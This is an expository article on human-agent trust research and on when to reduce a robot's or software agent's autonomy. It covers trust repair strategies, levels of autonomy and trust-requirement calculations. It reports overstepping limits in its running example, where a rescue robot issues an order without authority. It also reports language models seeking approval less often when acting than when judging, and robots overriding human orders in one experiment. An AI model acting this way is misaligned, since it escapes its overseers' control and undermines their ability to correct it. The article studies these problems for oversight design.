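# Reducing an agent's autonomy when human trust in it cannot be restored

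## Trust, autonomy and control authority

Reducing an agent's autonomy means taking some decisions away from a robot, a vehicle or a software agent and giving them to the people who work with it. People do this when a sensor fails or when a task turns out harder than they expected. They may also do it because they have stopped trusting the agent and nothing it does restores that trust. Research on human-robot teams and automation covers this situation, and people who work with agents built on language models now face it in practice.

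In *Put Words into Action*, Kroon (2025) put thirty participants through a mission much like the following one. A person leads two robots in searching a damaged building for survivors. One robot searches on its own, and the other moves only when the person tells it to. Ten minutes into the thirty-minute mission, the autonomous robot orders the other one into a side corridor without asking anyone, which it has no authority to do. The person objects, and the robot apologizes and promises to ask next time, but the person does not believe it.

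Switching the robot off would leave the team with one fewer searcher while there may still be survivors inside. Leaving its autonomy unchanged risks a second order. The team could also keep the robot working but let it make fewer decisions. Can people work well this way with an agent they do not trust, and must trust return for the arrangement to last? Answering requires defining "trust" and "autonomy" carefully, because each covers several things that can change separately.

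### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what an agent does, based on what the person expects of it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the agent that would justify that trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) uses three such qualities: capability, predictability and integrity (the moral side, such as keeping to the rules). The paper treats all three as components of trust itself, which one teammate estimates about another. These estimates should be distinguished from the agent's actual qualities because they can be too high or too low.

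A reliable agent can lose a person's trust because of a failure it did not cause. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots in a test area of about 200 square meters. In one condition, the experimenters cut the communications. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help and said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The robot could still drive and search as well as before. The participant's distrust was reasonable when applied to the robot and its radio link together, since an unresponsive robot is no use in a real gas leak, whatever the cause. It was mistaken when applied to the robot alone, but a person in the middle of a search cannot easily tell whether the robot or the link has failed.

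People can also make the opposite error and trust an agent too much. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a robot made a mistake that showed a lack of competence, then apologized, explained itself and made a promise, and participants' trust in it returned to its initial level. An apology does not make a robot more competent, so if the cause of the mistake was still present, participants were trusting an agent as unreliable as before. Kroon notes that people who trust too much contribute less themselves, while people who trust too little spend their effort on monitoring and end up with an uneven share of the work.

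The order in the rescue mission was a trust violation, an event in which an agent's conduct lowers a person's trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) links such events to robot behavior that falls short of human expectations, and lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the usual attempts at trust repair. This violation casts doubt on the robot's integrity more than its capability, because the robot competently did something it should not have done. Most of what researchers know about trust violations concerns plain mistakes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) says that events that call into question a robot's commitment to shared goals are under-explored.

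Reliance is the act of letting the agent do something. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), participants choose at the start of each trial whether to rely on a robot to deliver medicines by itself, which succeeds three times in four, or to steer it from a distance (teleoperation). Someone who lets the robot go may trust it, or may just be tired of steering.

*The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (Atkinson, 2015), a report to the US Air Force's research office, describes a survey that bears on how loosely the act of relying on an agent follows from the attitude of trust. Thirty-one respondents, from a pool of people who develop autonomous systems or decide on their use, rated the importance of 28 qualities in an agent. They then chose between a human and a machine in six scenarios, including a driverless taxi, a robot surgeon and an automated captain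 after a disaster at sea. They gave the highest ratings to doing no harm, being able to achieve the desired result, and making only errors that cause no harm. Their ratings of these three qualities did not correlate significantly with any of their choices.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because with so few respondents only correlations above roughly 0.36 could reach significance, and if nearly everyone rates safety as very important, the ratings have little room to correlate with anything. Other qualities reached significance in nine of the 168 comparisons, but chance would produce about eight. Respondents' choices correlated much more strongly with the benefit they saw in the machine, at between 0.48 and 0.63 in four of the scenarios. However, they rated the benefit after choosing, so some of the ratings may be justifications. The survey still gives reason not to infer reliance from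 what people say they value. The rescuer with twenty minutes left may well go on using a distrusted robot because there is no other searcher.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Autonomy has two everyday senses. Self-sufficiency is an agent's ability to act without help, and self-directedness is its freedom to act without permission. A planetary rover may find its own way over rocks for days while controllers on Earth choose every destination, so it is self-sufficient but hardly self-directed. A cheap robot vacuum is more self-directed than self-sufficient, because it is free to go anywhere in the house but gets stuck under the sofa.

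Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who studied teamwork between people and software agents, made the distinction more precise by sorting actions into sets.

| Set | Actions it contains | In the rescue mission |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | All actions under consideration, for any member of the team | Searching, lifting, opening doors, giving orders |
| Possible | Potential actions that someone could achieve in the present situation | Opening the north door drops out once rubble blocks it |
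| Performable | Possible actions that this agent has the ability and resources to do, alone or with others | Searching rooms, sending orders by radio, lifting a beam together with the other robot |
| Permitted | Actions that someone with authority allows this agent | Searching rooms and lifting, but not giving orders |
| Obligated | Actions that this agent must do | Reporting every survivor it finds |

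The potential, possible and performable sets are nested. The permitted set only partly overlaps them, because an agent may be permitted to do things it cannot do and able to do things it is not permitted to do. At any moment, it can properly take only actions that are both performable and permitted. Its obligations should also fall within this overlap, or it has a duty to do something impossible or forbidden. Self-sufficiency grows with the performable set, while self-directedness grows with the permitted set and shrinks as obligations increase.

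The robot's order to its partner was performable but not permitted. The robot's sensors, motors and radio still work as they did before the order, so when the person responds by taking decisions away from it, they shrink its permitted set and leave its performable set unchanged. They may also add an obligation, such as asking before it enters an occupied room. People normally respond this way even when the violation was one of capability. If the robot had misjudged a staircase and fallen, the person would have learned that its performable set was smaller than it had seemed. During the mission they could not enlarge that set, only stop sending the robot up stairs. Engineers might enlarge it later by repairing or retraining the robot.

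This robot has already overstepped one limit, so announcing a tighter one may achieve nothing. A narrower permission is only as effective as whatever enforces it, whether that is policy software that blocks a forbidden command or a radio that the person can switch off. (Strictly speaking, switching off the radio shrinks the performable set.) If enforcement depends on the robot's own compliance, the person still has to trust the robot's integrity, which is already in doubt.

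### Levels of autonomy

Designers often use a coarser description, a scale of levels of autonomy that runs from full human control to full agent control. Published versions have as many as ten steps. A short one is enough for most purposes:

1. The human decides and acts alone.
2. The agent offers several options and the human chooses.
3. The agent proposes one action and carries it out only if the human approves.
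4. The agent announces an action and carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time.
5. The agent acts and reports to the human afterwards.

On the longer scale that Kroon uses, an agent is partly autonomous once it proposes an action and waits for approval, and highly autonomous once it acts and only informs the human. Levels below partial autonomy are automation, in which a machine does some of the work but makes few of the decisions.

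It is better to assign an autonomy level to each task than to the whole robot. The rescue robot could go on searching rooms at level 5 while its orders to the other robot drop to level 3, where the person must approve each one. A single level for the robot would average the two and hide the change that mattered. Webb and Hunt point out that giving people more control reduces the trust requirement, which is the least trust at which it makes sense to let the agent do a given task at a given level. A person who approves every order needs much less trust in the robot than one who reads about the orders afterwards, so the requirement can fall even if the person's trust stays the same.

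### Joint activity and the division of control

Permissions and levels describe the agent by itself, but a rescue is joint activity, meaning that the parties' actions depend on each other and need coordinating. If the person takes over giving orders to the second robot, the first robot's search plan has to change too. Control authority is the right and the power to decide and act on some part of such work. A party can have the power without the right, as the robot did when it gave an order it had no right to give. Kroon adds that authority has a formal side, legitimate control from above, and a social side, which the parties negotiate as they work.

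Relative control authority is how control over some part of the work is divided between human and agent. Engineers call it adjustable autonomy when this division can change during the work, and adaptive autonomy when the system itself makes or prompts the change.

In *Shared awareness, autonomy and trust in human-robot teamwork*, Atkinson, Clancey and Clark (2014) proposed that trust in a team depends on the members keeping their mental models aligned, and that this alignment is also integral to fluid changes in relative control authority. A mental model here is a working picture of the task, the situation and the other members that each member uses to predict what will happen next.

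The full paper, which Atkinson reprinted in the report to the Air Force, explains the mechanism with a carpenter who expects a workmate to hold a board still while he nails it. If the board splits on a hidden knot, both are surprised. The paper calls this a bilateral expectation violation. Its cause probably lies outside the team, and gathering information will often resolve it. If the workmate lets go before the last nail is in, only the carpenter is surprised. The paper treats this unilateral violation as more worrying because it reveals that the two had different pictures of the job. Left uncorrected, it undermines predictability and then trust. The rescue robot's order is also a unilateral violation.

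The remedies they list include correcting shared beliefs, realigning the models, and changing tasks or control authority. The choice depends on who or what caused the violation, whether the unmet expectation was justified, and whether both parties had access to the same information. A change of control can vary along three dimensions, which they call commitment, specification and control. In the rescue, the person might state explicitly which rooms the robot should search, tell it how to search them, or take over the steering. They accept that this may make the work less efficient in exchange for more trust, as when a robot asks for step-by-step guidance.

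The paper is three pages long, reports no experiment, and presents the link between alignment and trust as a hypothesis. It also predicts that trust and smooth changes of control will increase together as shared awareness grows, which is doubtful for an agent that has lost trust for good. Aligned models produce trust only when the shared view of the agent is favorable. The rescuer may understand perfectly well that the robot will send orders whenever its search plan calls for them, whatever it has promised. This alignment is enough to shift control even without trust, because the rescuer knows which decision to take away from the robot and which ones it can keep.

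When a rescuer can no longer predict what the robot will do next, any new division of control is partly a guess. A unilateral violation tends to leave people in this position just when control has to change. Twenty minutes may not be enough for them to rebuild a full understanding of the robot, but person and robot need to agree at least on which of them now decides what.

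## When lost trust cannot be restored

The robot in the rescue mission has apologized and promised to ask next time, and the person still does not believe it. That is only one failed attempt. Someone who concludes that trust "cannot be restored" could mean any of four things:

- No repair works. Whatever the robot does, the person's trust stays where the violation left it.
- Repair works too slowly for the task. The person might trust the robot again after a week of good conduct, but the mission has twenty minutes left.
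- Trust recovers only in part and stays below the trust requirement. The person may again let the robot choose which rooms to search, but not let it give orders.
- Trust could return but should not, because the robot is as likely to overstep its authority as it was before.

The claim that no repair works is the hardest to establish, because an experiment can try only a few repairs, usually within an hour or so. Showing that repair is too slow requires only a deadline. Showing that trust is undeserved requires evidence about the agent, and the person's feelings are barely relevant. Whoever runs the team needs to know which case applies, because they can wait if people will trust the robot again next week, but need an engineer to fix it if it does not deserve their trust.

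### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Most research on trust repair concerns four strategies, usually delivered as short spoken or written messages. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood (2023) hypothesizes how each one works. An apology expresses regret and encourages the person to forgive. A denial shifts the blame elsewhere, so it works largely by misinforming. An explanation works by informing the person why the failure happened. A promise commits the agent to doing better and encourages the person to forget by drawing attention from the past to the future.

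Real messages often mix these. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise. The mix can determine whether a repair works. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent failed to warn participants of an approaching enemy in a simulated military mission. Trust recovered only when the agent expressed regret, and it recovered further when the agent also explained the failure. In a second experiment, regret with an explanation worked on civilians but not on soldiers, some of whom told the researchers that expressing regret is uncommon in the Dutch military. A repair that fails with one group may therefore work with another.

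*Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that a robot lost significantly more trust when it made a promise and then broke it than when it gave a general apology. The rescue robot has already promised to ask, so a second unauthorized order would probably do more damage than if it had only apologized. Trying to fix the problem may be safer than making a promise. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier work in which users trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing.

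### Three violations in a warehouse

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested all four trust repair strategies after repeated violations. Each of 240 participants worked with one robot to process ten boxes in a virtual warehouse. The robot presented each box, and the participant checked its serial number against a display before the robot moved it to a conveyor belt. The team gained a point for each correct box and lost one for each incorrect box. The robot presented a wrong box three times, and after each one it offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, depending on the participant's group.

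Afterwards, participants answered nine questions about how trustworthy they found the robot, covering its ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it acts for others rather than for itself). No strategy fully restored the ratings of overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore the benevolence ratings, about equally well. Denials were the least effective throughout.

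In *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news release about the experiment, Robert described three violations as "a possible limit" on full restoration, and Esterwood warned that robots risk losing trust "in a way that can not be recovered". Esterwood's claim goes well beyond the evidence. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a similar experiment on the same platform that took 15 to 25 minutes, with errors at the third, sixth and ninth of ten boxes. That left the robot one box in which to show that it had improved. A task this short can show that a sentence or two from the robot does not quickly undo three failures, but not what a month of correct boxes would do.

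Esterwood also acknowledges that the study measured trustworthiness only once. A single rating at the end cannot show whether an early repair worked before the next violation undid it, or whether trust was already rising again. *When Robots Say No* suggests that the violations may also have come too quickly for trust to recover between them. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence that repair is slow than that it is impossible.

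Another problem with treating the result as a failure of repair is that participants who kept rating the robot's ability lower were right. A robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten is worse at the job than one that picks none.

Repair also doesn't seem to become steadily less effective with each violation. In Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude*, 100 participants rated their trust before and after each of three violations, and repairs significantly affected trust only after the second. If each violation made people less forgiving, repair should have worked best after the first. This makes it doubtful that the third violation marks a general limit.

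Broader evidence suggests that trust repair is weak across many kinds of task. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. They compared repair strategies with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

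That comparison measures the effect of a message compared with no message, not how far trust recovers overall. If people regain trust by watching a robot do its work well, trust may recover almost fully even if the message contributes almost nothing.

### Messages compared with good performance

The hospital experiment in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* allows a direct comparison between messages and performance. The researchers analyzed data from 16 participants, who each completed 60 trials. After a failed delivery, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation (the cause and what staff were doing about it), an apology with a promise, or a denial.

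The researchers used a hidden Markov model to infer trust from behavior. In this model, each person is always in one of two states, high trust or low trust, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers estimated from the person's choices how likely each event was to move them from one state to the other.

| Event | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
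|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Participant steers the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

Long explanations repaired low trust better than any other message, and denials were best at preventing its loss. But one successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. (The last row does not show that steering a robot destroys trust. People may have taken the controls because their trust was already falling.)

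These estimates also give a rough idea of how long repair takes. The robot succeeded three times in four, so if it gave a long explanation after every failure, each autonomous delivery had a probability of 0.75 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.18, of restoring low trust. Repair would then take five or six deliveries on average. With denials, the average is a little over six, so the best message shortens recovery by less than one delivery. But participants with low trust let the robot deliver autonomously only about half the time, and their trust never rose while they steered. Recovery would therefore take around eleven trials, in an experiment where 60 trials took about an hour.

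On these figures, trust returns slowly and mostly through performance, so a distrusted agent that nobody lets work has little chance to earn it back. The figures are rough, though, because each message followed at most about sixty failures in the whole experiment. The gap between 0.10 and 0.04 may be due to a few events. The model also has only two states, so it cannot represent trust that recovers halfway and stops.

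### Why the findings conflict

Denial was the worst strategy in the warehouse but the best at preserving trust in the hospital. One likely reason is that participants could check the robot's denial more easily in the warehouse, where they had the serial number in front of them and could see that the robot had picked the wrong box. In the hospital, they learned of the failure from a system administrator and could not check whether the robot had received bad room information, as it claimed. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which denial did worse than no attempt to repair trust.

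Other strategies have an equally uneven record. Esterwood and Robert reviewed earlier work for the 2022 study and found that apologies repaired trust in three studies, did not repair it in three others, and made matters worse in one.

In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023) try to explain these mixed effects by treating repair as persuasion. They use the elaboration likelihood model from social psychology, which distinguishes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. On the central route, the message contains real information about the error, and the person has the motivation and mental capacity to think it through. On the peripheral route, the person responds to a simple cue, such as an expression of remorse, without examining it.

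Whether an apology leads to central processing depends on the person as well as the message. Pak and Rovira give the example of a self-driving car that swerves around a pothole and then apologizes without explaining why. A passenger who saw the pothole can work out the reason, so even a bare apology may lead to central processing, but a passenger who was reading has no information beyond the apology.

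The model predicts that trust repaired by the central route will last and that repeating the repair will strengthen the effect, whereas peripheral repair will be short-lived and weaken with repetition. High workload, distraction and time pressure all make people more likely to use the peripheral route. Studies differ in participants' workload, how often the repair is repeated and how soon afterwards trust is measured, so if the model is right, the same strategy should produce different results across studies.

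If the model is right, the rescuer is unlikely to benefit from an explanation. Someone with twenty minutes left to search a damaged building will probably not think through how the robot's planning software works. An apology might help, but its effect would fade, perhaps before the mission ended.

The evidence for the model is still thin. Pak and Rovira applied it to already published results, and few of those studies measured how participants processed the messages, so it is easy to fit the model to almost any outcome afterwards. In the hospital experiment, the long explanation repaired low trust better than the apology with a promise, which fits the model. But the short explanation, which the researchers also classed as central, did not repair trust.

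The warehouse result, where explanations did no better than apologies, may not be evidence against the model. In the 2022 study on the same platform, the robot's explanation was "I see, that was the wrong serial number," which contained only what participants could see for themselves. A better test would vary how busy people are and how informative the explanation is, then measure trust again days later.

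### Mistakes and choices

The robot's errors in the warehouse and the hospital were all failures of competence, whereas the rescue robot's order mainly raised doubts about its integrity. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared how people respond to an error and to a deliberate decision with the same bad result.

Forty-four students each went on two simulated reconnaissance missions behind a guide that was meant to detect explosives. Half followed a robot and half followed a virtual soldier, whose human operator they had met beforehand. In each mission, an explosive went off a few meters ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the guide later said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. Participants rated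 the guide from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it, and again after the explanation.

When the guide blamed its sensor, average ratings of its benevolence fell from 3.8 to 3.1 and then returned to 3.8. Integrity ratings also returned almost to their starting level, but ability ratings fell from 4.0 to 2.4 and recovered only to 3.0. When the guide said it had chosen the risk, ability ratings rose a little, integrity ratings hardly changed, and benevolence ratings fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7.

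The virtual soldier, who served as the human guide, did no better than the robot. The soldier's benevolence rating recovered from 3.1 to 3.8 after the sensor explanation but dropped from 3.1 to 2.7 after the soldier admitted making a choice. This suggests that the difference comes from how people judge intentions in general and has little to do with a particular suspicion of machines. The comparison is limited because participants met both kinds of guide as characters on a screen and could not reply to either.

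The result makes sense because each explanation affects what the person expects the agent to do in future. A competent guide can have a bad sensor, which somebody can replace. But if a guide accepts danger to save time, that priority will lead it to the same choice whenever time is short. An honest explanation makes the priority clearer. If the rescue robot explained that its search plan needed the other robot in the side corridor, the person would learn that it puts the plan above the limits of its authority, and would have good reason to expect another such order.

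The study does not establish that violations of integrity are beyond repair. The guide did not apologize for its choice, make any promise or change its conduct, and it had not told participants its priorities in advance. Kox suggests that disclosing them beforehand might have softened the reaction, and that soldiers might have accepted the choice more readily than students did. Every group also received an explanation, so some of the recovery after the sensor failure may have been due to time.

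Other experiments support the distinction between competence and integrity violations, but they don't settle which repair suits which violation. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that integrity violations lowered moral trust more, while competence violations affected trust in performance. After both kinds of violation, denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had a robot break a promise to participants in a competitive game and then either apologize or deny it. An apology helped when people attributed the violation to a lack of competence. Kox and colleagues note that some studies favor denial for integrity violations and others find the opposite.

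### Trust that ought to stay low

So far, repair has counted as a success when trust goes up. The objection is that a persuasive apology from an unreliable agent restores trust that ought to stay low. A more effective apology then does more harm, because the person relies on the agent when they should not. Kox and colleagues accept that trust should sometimes stay low. They describe falling trust as a functional response to malfunction, and say designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the agent deserves, rather than the highest trust possible.

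The hospital experiment shows how this can happen, although the researchers did not design it to. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully by itself, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 whenever they steered it. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it alone was worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100, or 12.5 points on average. Steering was worth more than twice as much in every trial. The researchers had told participants to maximize their score, so a participant who never trusted the robot to go alone would have done best.

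Successful trust repair made people more likely to send the robot out, which was the worse choice. They sent it out about half the time when their trust was low, and in at least nine trials out of ten when it was high. The most effective repair in the study gave participants a reason for confidence that was not true of the robots they were using. One of the long explanations, for example, was that a staff member had cleaned the camera lens, "so this won't happen again", but the experimenters kept the success rate at 75%.

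The researchers warn against denial when it involves deception or when the robot was at fault. They defend truthful denial, comparing it to a colleague explaining that a delivery failed because nobody was there to receive it. This is reasonable, since a person who blames the robot for someone else's mistake trusts it too little, and correcting them isn't manipulation. An accurate account of the fault would also have helped the participant in the gas-leak exercise who lost trust in a robot after the experimenters had cut its communications to judge that robot.

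But their warning is too narrow if it covers only denials. An explanation can also be false, and an apology that sounds sincere can raise trust without making any claim that someone could check. Even a true report can mislead. If a robot says that staff have cleaned its lens while a worse fault in its navigation remains, the person might trust it far too much. Whether a repair misleads depends both on what the agent tells the person and on whether the resulting trust fits how the agent will behave.

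The messages had little effect in the meta-analysis of 22 studies, so the danger that they will fool people is smaller on average, but anyone a message does persuade is still at risk. Designers are also looking for more effective strategies. If they find them without making the agents more reliable, the objection will become more serious.

After a violation of integrity, the agent's own message is especially poor evidence that it can be trusted again, because its honesty or respect for rules is in doubt. The rescuer has no good reason to rely on the robot's promise. A log of the robot's commands, or an engineer's finding that the order came from a software fault that is now gone, would be better grounds for trusting it again, but the rescuer has neither during the mission.

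## When reducing autonomy is the right response

The rescuer cannot find out during the mission whether the robot deserves trust again. Webb and Hunt describe a way to go on working without settling that question. In their view, a team needs only enough trust for the task in front of it. If it has too little, it can raise trust, or it can change the arrangement so that less trust will do. They call this trust satisficing. (The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.)

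### Trust that is good enough

In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) doubted that people and robots can align on individual or team values. They thought alignment might be possible only on goals and legal principles. If so, some decisions will need a person, however well the robot performs.

Webb and Hunt add that the trust requirement changes during a mission. A drone flying near civilians needs much more trust than a slow rover mapping an empty building. A robot can therefore fall short of the requirement without doing anything wrong, for example when the team moves from an empty building to an occupied one. Satisficing can also mean lowering trust. If people trust the robot more than its abilities justify, the team can warn them of its limits, which Webb and Hunt call trust dampening.

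People reduce an agent's autonomy for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to let the agent regain their trust by doing well under supervision, which fails if trust does not return. The other is to make trust less necessary, which can succeed even if trust never recovers. This second purpose is the one that matters when trust cannot be restored.

Webb and Hunt offer a framework, and they report no experiment that tests this step. The case for it rests mainly on an argument, which has four premises:

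1. It makes sense for a person to share a task with an agent only if the person's trust meets the trust requirement.
2. Reducing the agent's autonomy lowers the requirement.
3. Nobody can raise trust to the original requirement in the time available.
4. The person can carry the added control.

The conclusion is that the agent's autonomy should fall until the person's trust meets the requirement, and no further.

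### Calculating the trust requirement

Suppose a company has a software agent that corrects records in its database. Let G be the gain from a correct change, L the loss from a wrong one, and M the value of having an employee make the change by hand. If the agent is right with probability p, delegating a change is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. Delegation therefore pays when

pG − (1 − p)L ≥ M,

which rearranges to

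p ≥ (M + L) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the trust requirement, expressed as a probability. The requirement rises with the value of manual work. It also rises with the loss from a mistake, as long as a correct change by the agent is worth more than manual work. The formula simplifies trust to the person's estimate of p, but someone may think an agent is usually right and still be unwilling to depend on it.

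Let M be 2, because the employee gets the change right but the working time offsets most of its value. Under full autonomy, G is 10 and L is 90, since a wrong change may spread to invoices and orders before anyone notices. Under approval, a reviewer reads each change before the agent makes it. The review takes time, which lowers G to 7, but it stops most wrong changes, which lowers L to 10.

| Arrangement | G | L | Trust requirement | Average value if p = 0.80 | Average value if p = 0.97 |
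|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 10 | 90 | 0.92 | −10.0 | 7.0 |
| Approval, alert reviewers | 7 | 10 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Approval, tired reviewers | 7 | 40 | 0.89 | −2.4 | 5.6 |
| Manual work | – | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the company believes the agent is right 80% of the time, it should require approval for the agent's changes rather than let it work alone or go back to manual work. Approval is worth 3.6 per change, compared with 2 for manual work.

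This depends on the reviewers. If they grow tired and L rises to 40, the requirement rises to about 0.89, so approval also fails and manual work is best. If we ignore the small loss from changes that reviewers stop, an L of 10 means reviewers catch eight out of nine wrong changes, and an L of 40 means they catch five out of nine. With p at 0.80, approval beats manual work only if they catch at least four out of five.

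The words "and no further" in the conclusion need a qualification, because the formula compares each level of autonomy only with manual work, not with the other levels. If p were 0.94, the agent would meet the requirement for full autonomy, but full autonomy would be worth 4.0 per change and approval about 6.0. In this example, full autonomy is worth more than approval only when p is above about 0.96. A team that satisfices by stopping at the first level that meets the requirement gets an acceptable result, but not necessarily the best one. A company with good estimates should compare the levels directly.

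The requirement also differs between actions by the same agent. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) sets a confidence threshold that stays the same or rises as actions become more severe. An agent acts alone inside its limits, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside them. The database agent might correct a phone number without approval but need approval to delete a customer record.

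*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model in which each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows, because errors feed into later actions that nobody checks either. At one assumed rate of spread, if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of a review, the best choice is to leave about 8% of actions unreviewed. If the harm exceeds the cost of a review, people should review everything. These figures are invented, like those in the database example, but the model gives another reason to expect that the best arrangement will often lie between full autonomy and none. It also shows why a company should not assume that L stays constant as it reviews less.

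### Testing the premises

Premise 1 can accommodate the fact that people, like the rescuer, often work with agents they distrust, because M in the formula is low when they have no good alternative. If leaving rooms unsearched is worth −50, and G and L are the same as for the fully autonomous database agent, the requirement falls from 0.92 to 0.40. It would then be sensible for a rescuer who thinks the robot is right half the time to use it. People may still rely on an agent below the requirement, but Premise 1 implies that they lose by doing so.

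Premise 2 is false for some reductions in autonomy. If reviewers were so inattentive that L under approval was 60, the requirement would be about 0.93, slightly higher than for full autonomy, because the company would be paying for reviews that stopped few mistakes. Reducing autonomy lowers the requirement only if the added control prevents enough harm to justify its cost, and someone has to check this for each arrangement.

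Software outside the agent should also hold back any action that needs approval until a person approves it, rather than leaving the agent to decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested language models both on judging whether a proposed action should go ahead and on acting with tools that could carry it out. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging. If a company relies on the agent to request approval, reviewers may never see some changes they would have rejected.

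A user can also lower L by restricting the agent's permissions, without having to approve its actions. *DelegationBench* gives the example of an agent clearing out a downloads folder. The user can restore a generated thumbnail within 30 days if the agent moves it to the trash, but not if the agent deletes it permanently. Taking away the agent's permission to delete permanently greatly reduces the loss from a mistake and requires no time for reviews.

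Premise 3 depends on the deadline. Repair messages have small effects, and an agent earns trust back mainly by performing well, which takes time the rescuer does not have. But *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) argues that robots should work to raise trust instead of passively matching their autonomy to it, because matching low trust can lead to disuse or micromanagement, which adds to people's workload and wastes what the robot knows.

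The researchers tested their approach with 16 students in a simulated earthquake rescue. Each student worked with two robots to find and treat victims while gas leaked in one building, and only the robots could sense the gas. The researchers defined a robot's autonomy by how often it kept to its own plan when the student ordered something else. In one condition, each robot's autonomy stayed at a level based on the trust the student reported after practice. In the other, the robots estimated trust during the mission, adjusted their autonomy, and tried to repair trust, for example by explaining why they had refused an order. Students working with the robots that adjusted their autonomy avoided an explosion in nearly every trial, significantly more often than with the fixed-autonomy robots, and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred the robots that adjusted, though two said people should still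 be able to override them.

The result weakens premise 3 less than it seems to, because the robots in the comparison condition did not adjust at all, so the experiment did not test passive matching. The experiment also favored autonomy. An explosion counted as failure and only the robots could detect the danger, so a robot that refused an order to go elsewhere often had good reason. Li and Zhang attribute the students' low initial trust to unfamiliarity. A robot can reasonably try to overcome that, but it does not follow that a robot should keep its autonomy after giving people good reason to distrust it. Their objection is best read as a warning that premise 3 can stop being true, so a team should not keep an agent at a low level of autonomy after trust has returned.

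Premise 4 is often the weakest. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) distinguish delegation based on weak dependence, where people could do the task themselves but prefer not to, from delegation based on strong dependence, where they lack something the task requires, such as up-to-date local knowledge, expertise, physical skill or fast enough reactions. Giving more control to someone who lacks these things can make the work less safe. Even a capable person may need time to take over after only watching. The argument therefore applies only where someone has checked that the person can do the extra work.

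### When the distrust is mistaken

The company's estimate of 80% may be wrong. If the agent is actually right 97% of the time, full autonomy would be worth 7.0 per change, approval about 6.5 and manual work 2. Through unwarranted distrust, the company would then lose about 0.5 per change under approval and 5 under manual work, a difference of about 4,500 over a thousand changes.

This is a strong reason to prefer a moderate reduction when nobody knows whether the distrust is justified. Choosing approval over full autonomy loses about 0.5 per change if the agent is as good as 97%, but saves 13.6 if it is as bad as the company fears.

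Approval also lets the company find out which is true, provided it measures the agent's success rate before anyone corrects the work. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that people should use this rate to decide how much to authorize. The rate after correction depends on both the agent's competence and the reviewer's diligence.

The database example shows how misleading the corrected rate can be. Suppose the agent makes 100 proposals and 80 are right. Alert reviewers approve all 80 and stop eight out of nine of the wrong ones, so about two mistakes get through and around 97% of the changes that reach the database are correct. A manager who looked only at the database would conclude that the agent was ready for full autonomy, even though it would lose 10 per change without review.

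What a team should do depends both on whether the distrust is warranted and on whether a person can take over.

| | A person can take over | Nobody can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust is warranted | Reduce autonomy until trust meets the requirement, and repair the agent later | Stop the task or replace the agent |
| Distrust is unwarranted | Reduce autonomy as little as possible, and check the agent's record | Keep the agent working, and correct the mistaken belief |

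A team can replace an agent only if another one is available. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes that team members score one another on capability, predictability and integrity as they work. If the agent best suited to a job has a low score, the team may do better to give the job to the next most suitable agent, as long as it is also likely to stay within moral and legal limits. Baber and colleagues illustrate the idea with four simulated agents in a maze, so they have not shown that real teams can produce reliable scores. In the rescue, the second robot could take over the first one's rooms, but only if the rescuer had time to direct it.

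Stopping an agent can be worse than letting it continue. If people distrust the software flying an aircraft but nobody on board can fly, switching the software off will cause a crash. M in the formula is then so low that even a poor agent meets the requirement.

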